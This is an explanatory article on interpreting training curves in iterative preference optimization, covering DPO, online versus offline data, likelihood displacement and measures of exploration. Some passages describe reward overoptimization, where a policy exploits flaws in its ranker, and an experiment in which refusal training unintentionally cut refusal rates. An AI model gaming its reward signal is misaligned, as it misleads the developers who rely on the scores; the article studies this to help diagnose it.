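# Telling exploration from forgetting in training curves of iterative preference optimization

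## Iterative preference optimization and the curves it produces

Iterative preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining (predicting text at large scale) and supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), when the model can already hold a conversation and its developers want it to give answers that people would choose. The training runs in rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to each of many prompts, a person or another model ranks them, and an optimizer makes the higher-ranked responses more probable relative to the lower-ranked ones. The next round starts from the updated model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which they treat as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy or one close to it.

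Developers track each round with several curves, which can give conflicting signals. Halfway through a team's second round, for example, the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's output to a baseline's) may have risen while the policy's agreement with a fixed set of human preference pairs has fallen. The team then has to decide whether to continue the run. Stopping wastes the round if the policy is reaching better answers than the old dataset contains, but continuing makes things worse if the policy is losing abilities or exploiting flaws in the ranker.

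Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found much the same under controlled conditions. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on four tasks, including summarization and helpful dialogue. They kept the loss function the same and took the data either from a fixed set of response pairs (offline training) or from the policy itself (online training). At a given distance from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, which an 11-billion-parameter model judged in place of human raters. But their accuracy at classifying the fixed pairs stayed just under 50 percent, while the offline policies reached 60 to 70 percent. Each accuracy reading used a sample of 256 pairs, so its standard error is about three percentage points, and a reading just under 50 percent is hard to distinguish from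 chance. Even so, the online policies got better at writing responses without getting better at classifying the fixed pairs.

### One round, step by step

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an open recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older family of methods to which this one belongs.) A round goes like this:

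1. The policy writes a batch of responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half of them at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied.
2. A reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single score, scores every response. The best and the worst response to each prompt become a preference pair, unless they are identical.
3. An optimizer updates the policy on the collected pairs with the DPO loss, explained below.
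4. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round, and the new pairs join the old ones.

After three rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a GPT model, was 31.3 percent. The supervised starting model scored 10.2 percent, and a single offline run of DPO scored 22.5 percent.

Nearly every step has variants, and these change how to read the curves. People are the obvious choice to rank responses, but Dong and colleagues could not afford them and trained their reward model on existing preference datasets instead. Online AI feedback, which Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* implements, prompts a language model to pick the better of two fresh responses. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the loop to chains of reasoning that end in an answer, and pairs high-reward chains with low-reward ones. The ranker may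 also change between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a setup in which each round collects new labels on the latest policy's outputs and trains a new reward model on them before optimizing the policy. Dong and colleagues keep the same reward model even as the policy moves away from where it started.

A team can also train on the latest round's pairs alone, on all pairs so far, or on a sample from each round.

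The last choice is the reference policy, a frozen model. Training measures the policy's distance from it and penalizes that distance. Dong and colleagues kept the supervised model as the reference in all three rounds, even though each round started from the previous round's policy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also freezes the reference at initialization and rebuilds the preference pairs every epoch. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) and *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead replace the reference with the model from the end of the previous round, which resets the distance curve to zero.

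### The objective and the loss

The update step goes back to an objective that weighs reward against distance:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the distribution $d$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy is from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and swapping the two distributions generally gives a different value. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

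The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. The reweighting can be drastic. Dong and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$. At that setting, if two responses are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.5, the optimal policy favours the better one by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A policy that does exactly what the objective asks will therefore move away from its reference, and a KL divergence above zero is no sign of a fault.

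Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around this. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, sets out the derivation. First, solve the closed form for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Next, assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of two rewards enters this formula, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except probabilities:

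$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

with

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average is over preference pairs, each with a chosen (winning) response $y_w$ and a rejected (losing) response $y_l$, and $\theta$ denotes the policy's trainable parameters. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference does, scaled by $\beta$. Pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly get more weight in the gradient.

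When the policy and the reference are the same model, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If each round takes a new reference and starts training from that same model, the loss jumps back to 0.693 at every round boundary, even though the model hasn't changed. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less probable.

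### What each curve uses

| Curve | Quantity | Text behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Mean score from the reward model | Responses that the current policy writes |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons that the policy's output wins | The policy's outputs and a baseline's outputs to the same prompts |
| KL divergence | Mean log-ratio of policy probability to reference probability | Responses that the current policy writes |
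| Preference accuracy | Share of pairs on which the policy favours the response people chose | A fixed set of human-labelled pairs |
| Log-probability of the chosen response | Mean of log π(chosen response) | Dataset responses in offline training, fresh samples in online training |
| Entropy | Spread of the policy's predictions for the next token | Dataset responses or fresh samples, depending on the software |
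| Benchmark scores | Usually the share of correct answers | The policy's answers to fixed test questions |

The right-hand column explains a good part of the team's puzzle. Win rate and preference accuracy can diverge without contradiction because win rate depends on what the policy now writes, while preference accuracy depends on the probabilities it assigns to text from another source. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the policy may hardly ever produce such text itself.

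Dashboard labels make this easy to miss. In the *DPO Trainer* from TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, the curve "rewards/accuracies" gives the share of dataset pairs on which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The library's online trainer logs a curve of the same name, but computes it on pairs that the policy has just written and a judge or reward model has just ranked. When a team moves from offline to online training, the label stays the same even though the number is no longer computed on the human pairs. Entropy has a similar problem. The offline trainer averages it over the dataset's responses, while the curve for PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF) in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses sampled responses. Only the PPO curve shows whether the model's own output is becoming more uniform.

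Preference accuracy also has two definitions, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher raw probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the chosen response has gained more, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Suppose the reference assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the chosen response and −100 to the rejected one, and training moves these to −115 and −105. The pair is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy, because the policy would still write the rejected response far more often. Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice, since users receive samples from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference. However, ranking accuracy is affected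 by length, because longer responses get lower probabilities for containing more tokens. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, they measured a ranking accuracy of 42 percent without a correction for length and 54 percent with one.

Win rate depends on the judge's settings. Dong and colleagues' final model scored 31.3 percent under one configuration of AlpacaEval 2 and 37.2 percent under another. Hugging Face's guide to online DPO treats rising reward scores for both chosen and rejected responses as a sign of improvement, but that holds only while the reward model still judges well on the kind of response the policy has started to write.

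### Human-written and human-labelled data

"Human preference data" can mean responses that people wrote, or pairs of responses that models wrote and people only chose between. The second kind is the classic arrangement in RLHF. The two kinds have different sources of text, so distance from the data means something different for each.

A policy that moves away from human-written responses may be getting worse, but not necessarily. In Hugging Face's tests on a summarization task, a 6.9-billion-parameter model won 41.5 percent of comparisons with human-written reference summaries before online DPO and 74.2 percent afterwards, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. If the judge is right, the model's summaries are now usually better than the human ones, and they could not have become so while staying close to them.

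In human-labelled comparisons, an older model wrote the responses, and the raters judged only which of the two was better, not whether either was good. A fall in the log-probability of these responses therefore mostly reflects how far the policy has moved from the model that wrote them. Preference accuracy is more informative on such data because it measures whether the policy's ordering matches the raters'. Even so, a pair that the policy now orders wrongly may consist of two responses it would no longer give.

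### Four explanations of a divergence

One possible explanation for the team's run is productive exploration. Exploration is a shift of probability towards responses that were rare before, and it is productive if those responses are better by the standard that the developers want the training to serve. Theory gives a reason to expect some of this from on-policy data. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved that each sufficiently large batch moves the policy to where its next samples carry more information about the target. The number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a learner that only has samples from the initial policy. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a ranker whose labels follow the true preferences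 exactly. Real rankers do not meet the second assumption, and they also warn that repeated training on one AI annotator can lead to overfitting.

Forgetting is a fall in performance on something the model could do earlier. It is lasting if the performance does not return without substantial retraining. Dong and colleagues seem to have encountered forgetting when they pushed the AlpacaEval 2 win rate up to 44.8 percent and scores on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. They released a model with a 31.3 percent win rate instead. That model solved more grade-school maths problems than its supervised starting point (80.7 percent against 74.2) and slightly fewer of the programming problems in the MBPP benchmark (60.8 against 62.3).

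Value drift is a change during training in the stances a model expresses on questions that call for a value judgement. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put questions such as whether to stop immigration to models at successive checkpoints and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Capability tests can miss this kind of change entirely. During supervised fine-tuning on one set of chat logs, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while the authors saw no degradation on standard benchmarks. (The preference training they tested afterwards moved stances much less.)

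Reward overoptimization occurs when the score from a learned reward model rises while quality by the intended standard falls. Wolf and colleagues explain that as the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores for these responses become unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy drifted away from the original pairs, and that the policy's true performance rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. A rising win rate does not rule out overoptimization, because the judge may share the reward model's biases.

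The four can occur together, sometimes within the same change of behaviour. Dong and colleagues found that their reward model's scores correlated weakly with response length, and that the trained policy wrote much longer responses than the supervised model. Some of those longer answers may well be more complete, which would be productive exploration. Others may score higher only because they are long. If the model also lost the ability to answer in one line on request, that would be forgetting, and the average curves would combine all three effects.

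Forgetting is the easiest of the four to establish, because developers can compare the model with an earlier checkpoint. To tell productive exploration from value drift, they have to decide what the training is for. Suppose a model's answers about immigration shift from neutral to supportive during a round. This is value drift by definition. It is also productive exploration if the developers want the answers raters like best, but not if they want a model that stays neutral on contested policies, and the logs would look identical in both cases. In a run meant to reduce sycophancy, a change in the model's positions may be the goal. The developers have to set the standard before they interpret the curves, and it can't be the reward model's score, because overoptimization always looks like progress by that measure.

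## Why scores on human preference data can fall while outputs improve

Preference accuracy depends only on how the policy scores the two responses in each pair, while output quality depends on all the responses the policy is likely to generate, weighted by their probability.

### One human pair and a response outside it

Suppose people compared responses A and B to a prompt and chose A. Response C was rare at the time, so nobody rated it. The quality column gives each response's score by the intended standard, a score nobody can observe directly in a real run.

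| Response | Quality | Probability before the round | Probability after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C (not in the dataset) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| All others, on average | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Expected quality is the sum of quality times probability:

$$0.20(0.7)+0.10(0.4)+0.05(0.9)+0.65(0.5)=0.55$$

$$0.05(0.7)+0.06(0.4)+0.60(0.9)+0.29(0.5)\approx 0.74$$

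Before the round, the policy was twice as likely to write A as B. Afterwards it is slightly more likely to write B, so the pair counts as an error under ranking accuracy. If the old policy serves as the reference, the pair is also an error under reward accuracy, because A's probability has fallen to a quarter of its old value and B's only to 60 percent. The log-probability of A has dropped by 1.39 nats, and with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss on the pair has risen from 0.693 to 0.738. Every curve computed on the human pair got worse, even though the policy's answers improved by about a third.

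Suppose instead that C is a fluent fabrication with a quality of 0.1, and nothing else changes. Expected quality then falls from 0.51 to 0.26, but the accuracy, the loss and the log-probability of A are the same in both versions, because none of them depends on C's quality. The KL divergence from the old policy is also the same, at about 1.16 nats (if the probabilities of the other responses shrink in proportion). Telling the two versions apart requires sampling from the policy and judging the outputs.

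The example makes human preference data look more informative about the policy's outputs than it is. A and B together start with 30 percent of the probability, whereas a real response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −100, or odds of less than one in $10^{43}$. At those odds, the policy will effectively never write either response again, however it ranks them. Preference accuracy is worth tracking only because a change that favours A over B should also favour other responses that resemble A, and whether it does has to be tested empirically.

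*Preference learning made easy* makes this argument formally. It sets two conditions for an evaluation. When each model can give only one response, the evaluation must agree with the raters. When a model can give many, the evaluation must weight them by how often the model gives them. The paper proves that only win rate and close variants of it meet both conditions. Accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second. The DPO loss fails too, and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate even when the pairs are freshly sampled from the current policy. The proof takes the raters' preferences as given, so it does not show that win rate is reliable when the judge is bad.

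### Two experiments from 2024

The experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which online policies won more comparisons than offline ones but classified the fixed pairs worse, is probably the best-known evidence for this split. Its design rules out one easy explanation, that the raters and the judge simply wanted different things. The 11-billion-parameter judge had also relabelled all the pairs, so a single standard applied to both measurements. (This also means that the labels were not people's own.)

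The online policies may not have lost anything. Tang and colleagues computed accuracy relative to the supervised starting model, so it began at chance by construction. The online policies never rose above chance, so they failed to gain an ability that the offline policies gained, on pairs that the offline policies had trained on. If accuracy instead falls from 65 percent to 55, the policy now misranks some pairs that it once ranked correctly.

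Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against accuracy and found little positive correlation, even among the offline checkpoints alone. They warn against concluding from the pooled runs that better classification makes writing worse, because online training never optimizes for a fixed set of pairs. As soon as the policy improves on one batch, the next batch comes from a slightly different distribution. They also tested whether the policies could rank pairs of their own samples, and none did significantly better than guessing. A policy can evidently write better responses without its probabilities ranking those responses correctly.

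Chen and colleagues found that scores on human preference data can also rise without outputs improving. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with offline DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue pairs, and measured its win rate on 500 prompts from the training set, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still improving at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would not have caught the problem. The same pattern appeared across a set of models for which they had varied the influence of the reference policy.

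Their work also explains why ranking accuracy moves so slowly. If the reference favors the rejected response by $c$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the pair from the previous section, the reference assigns log-probabilities of −120 (chosen) and −100 (rejected), so $c$ is 20, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. When the validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected less than a tenth of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The level of ranking accuracy therefore depends mostly on the reference policy, so a low level is weak evidence about the training, and a change in the level is more informative.

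### Later tests

Most of these results come from models of under 3 billion parameters, although Tang and colleagues also trained policies of up to 11 billion and found that the gap between online and offline training persisted. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land et al., 2024) reports experiments on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The experiments used three offline losses, including DPO, with six settings of each, and a reward model estimated how likely the outputs were to beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other competitors. Neither a higher likelihood of the chosen responses nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected reliably raised this win probability. With DPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline in win probability after about 1,000 steps. However, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood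 tended to answer factual questions better. A policy that moves away from the dataset may therefore lose some knowledge that chat comparisons seldom test.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains variants of DPO with extra labels that mark which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. One variant was best at classifying held-out pairs, but another wrote the best responses. Replacing the extra labels with noise slightly raised the first variant's accuracy on held-out pairs and lowered its win rate. Because this accuracy can rise while the responses get worse, it is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

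*AMaPO* (2025) still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of training, on the grounds that win rates are expensive and that accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. It cites Chen and colleagues for that range, but they measured distance in the model's weights, not KL divergence, so their result gives no KL threshold that a team could apply to its own run. It supports a looser rule, that accuracy is more reliable early in a run than late.

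### Where the lost probability goes

Because the DPO loss measures only the gap between A and B, it can also improve while A loses probability. Suppose the round in the A/B/C example had lowered A from 0.20 to 0.10 and B from 0.10 to 0.01, with C again ending at 0.60. A goes from twice as likely as B to ten times as likely, and the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.616. Expected quality is then 0.76 if C is the excellent response and 0.28 if C is the fabrication.

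Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of the chosen responses as the preference loss falls. It is common. Tang and colleagues saw the chosen responses lose probability in all their runs, most steeply in the offline ones. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

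To test whether the drop needs a complicated cause, they used a minimal version of preference training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

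| Model | Trained preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also yes and Yeah |
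| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

"Other spellings" means variants in capitalization or with a leading space, which count as separate tokens. The size of a fall does not show how harmful it is. The largest in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the model kept answering yes with different capitalization or spacing. The smallest, from 0.65 to 0.44, moved probability towards the opposite answer.

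The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which scores each token $z$ by taking the dot product of its vector $W_z$ and the model's internal representation of the text so far. Training on a pair of one-token responses moves that representation along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, every other token's log-probability then changes according to how well its vector lines up with this difference. If the two tokens are near-synonyms, the subtraction cancels much of the meaning they share, and the remaining vector can point almost anywhere, including towards the opposite meaning.

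For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score that a team can compute before training. Let $h_w$ be the sum of the model's internal representations over the positions of the chosen response, and $h_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h_w,h_l\rangle-\lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

and a high value means that the model represents the two responses in much the same way. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard dataset by this score and trained on 512 at a time from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores in a subset, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. Pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, predicted nothing of the sort.

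#### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The harmful case used pairs that the models had written themselves. Razin and colleagues took two models that were already fairly safe, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred to non-refusals. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, with refusal as the only goal.

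The loss fell as intended, but refusal rates on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. In most pairs, both responses were refusals, and training shifted some of their probability to compliant responses. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

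This case matters for iterative training because the better a model is at some behaviour, the more often both of its samples show it, and the more often the ranker has to choose between nearly equal responses. Razin and colleagues sampled their pairs once, from the starting model, so their experiment corresponds to a single round. They also think that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there.

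#### Other routes for displaced probability

When training lowers the probability of some responses, that probability often moves to responses the model already favoured. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and traces it to the part of the DPO update that pushes rejected responses down. When a gradient step lowers one token's score, it raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. The effect gets stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely, as happens late in an offline run. Squeezing would make the policy more repetitive, but not necessarily worse. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that two policies can improve equally on the preference objective while redistributing probability quite differently.

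Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that displacement has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a fall in the entropy among these ten, particularly after a rise. They take this to mean that other tokens have become more likely than those of the chosen response. The other is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability. This makes the output more random, and the model can suddenly switch between languages.

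Good responses can become less likely even when training samples come from the current policy. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using maths problems and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question, then makes the better-than-average ones more likely and the others less likely. They applied one update per question to models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For some questions, the correct answers gained almost no probability or lost some, typically where the wrong answers were nearly right and shared most of their steps. Removing the penalty on wrong answers made the correct ones gain far more probability in many cases. But average performance was 1.3 percent lower than with ordinary GRPO, so making correct answers more likely did not necessarily make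 the model better. In models that use search tools, though, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that the same decline accelerated over training and ended in collapse, so it can be an early symptom of a serious failure. Both papers studied tasks with checkable answers, not training on human preferences.

### When static data is still ahead of the policy

Even if old pairs can mislead, whether a team should train only on fresh samples depends on the model, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. In a first round of DPO, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as static pairs did, but improved Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. The static responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written answers, and one preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. Because no human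 labels were involved, these results are about fixed data in general. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
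| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Zephyr did best when trained on static data first and its own samples second. Two rounds on its own samples scored 14 points lower. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. Early on, the model has learned little about the ranker's preferences and rarely samples a good response, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. Later, once it has learned the basics, high-quality responses help more, and its own samples can supply them.

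To check that quality mattered, and not just which model wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. In the first round, this gained 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from the static data. In the second, after a first round on static data, it gained 8.6, compared with 3.0 from more static data and 12.5 from Zephyr's own samples. The Llama-3 responses therefore gave more than half of the second-round advantage that on-policy data had over static data, even though they were off-policy. But quality cannot explain everything, because when Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs from their best online policy, the result was barely better than the supervised starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, probably because they resembled what the model being trained already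 produced.

To tell the stages apart, Sun and colleagues propose using the preference model to compare two responses from the policy with two from the static dataset for each prompt. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model is ready to train on its own data. The share of wins was 0.62 for the untrained Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr before its static round and 0.66 after it, and 0.23 for Phi-2. Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also fitted the rule. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round on its own samples, when the share was 0.58 but static data still helped more than on-policy data (8.5 points against 5.5). The stages also do not explain why Llama-3, trained with a different loss, fell from 28.9 to 12.7 percent when on-policy data followed static data.

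### Interpreting a fall on human data

The comparison that Sun and colleagues use to choose training data can also help interpret a fall in preference accuracy, although they did not test it for that. If the policy's fresh responses beat those in the human dataset on most prompts, most of the answers in the pairs are worse than what the policy now writes, and ranking them wrongly matters little. If the dataset's responses still win, the policy is moving away from text that is better than its own, and the fall deserves attention. The judge in this comparison should not be the model that ranks the training pairs, because a policy that exploits the ranker would win even if its responses were no better.

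A fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses is much weaker evidence. It happened both in runs that improved and in runs that went wrong, and the single-token experiments show that even a near-total loss of probability can be just a change of spelling. The fall is more worrying when a prompt has only a few, similar acceptable answers, as with refusals, facts or a required format. Then a team learns more by counting how many sampled answers show the behaviour than by tracking the probability of one wording. Counting refusals would have revealed the damage to Llama-3 immediately, even though the loss curve looked healthy.

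For open-ended prompts, someone has to read what the policy now writes. In the A/B/C example, C would appear about once in twenty samples from the checkpoint before the round, and about twelve times in twenty samples from the checkpoint after it. A rater could then compare C with A, a comparison the human dataset never included.

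## How to measure exploration during training

Counting response C in twenty samples was easy because the A/B/C example has only one rare response that matters. In a real run, nobody knows in advance which rare responses to look for, so a team needs metrics it can compute on any batch of samples.

One such quantity is novelty, which measures how improbable the policy's samples are under the starting model, $\pi_0$. The team runs each new response through a frozen copy of $\pi_0$ and records $-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, usually per token to correct for length. In the example, C scores 3.0 nats and A scores 1.6.

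Diversity is how much the samples for one prompt differ from each other, and it can fall while novelty rises. If "all others" in the example stands for many different responses, two samples are identical about 5 percent of the time before the round and about 37 percent of the time after it. The policy explored by moving towards a rare response, which made its samples less diverse.

Neither number depends on whether the responses are any good. Coverage does. Loosely, it is the probability that the policy gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with a coverage profile:

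$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy that produces good responses. The profile is the share of responses sampled from $\pi^*$ that $\pi$ makes at least $N$ times less probable than $\pi^*$ does. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling (drawing $N$ responses and keeping the best) to work.

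The KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$, which reverses the order used on a preference-training dashboard, is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can improve while the tail gets worse. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models to predict text in a graph-reasoning task with checkable answers, KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes deteriorated. For large $N$, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. Teams can't compute the profile in an ordinary run because it requires the probabilities of the unknown $\pi^*$, but they can draw many samples and see how good the best ones are.

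### Pass@k and best-of-k quality

For tasks with checkable answers, the standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 40 percent of the time and another 5 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 doubles from 0.225 to 0.45, but average pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.50 because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

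Chat responses have no answer key, so the counterpart for preference training is the expected quality of the best of $k$ samples:

$$B_k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\,q(x,y_i)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the quality that a judge assigns. $B_1$ is just the mean quality. The table compares a starting policy with three policies that training might produce from it, on a single prompt. An excellent response has quality 0.9, a decent one 0.6, a poor one 0.3 and gibberish 0. Each kind is a single response, except that the gibberish is spread evenly over 100 strings.

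| Policy | What it writes | Entropy (nats) | Mean quality | Best-of-8 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% excellent, 40% decent, 50% poor | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Concentrated | 100% decent | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Explored | 60% excellent, 40% decent | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Degraded | 10% excellent, 40% decent, 50% gibberish | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The degraded policy has by far the highest entropy, and it would also score highest on novelty, because gibberish is very improbable under the starting model. The policy that explored productively has lower entropy than the starting model. A team that used entropy or novelty to measure exploration would therefore pick the degraded policy.

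Both mean quality and best-of-8 quality have to be measured. Best-of-8 quality is needed to detect that the concentrated policy has lost its excellent responses, which the mean alone would not show. The mean is needed to detect the gibberish, because one good sample in eight is enough to keep best-of-8 quality high.

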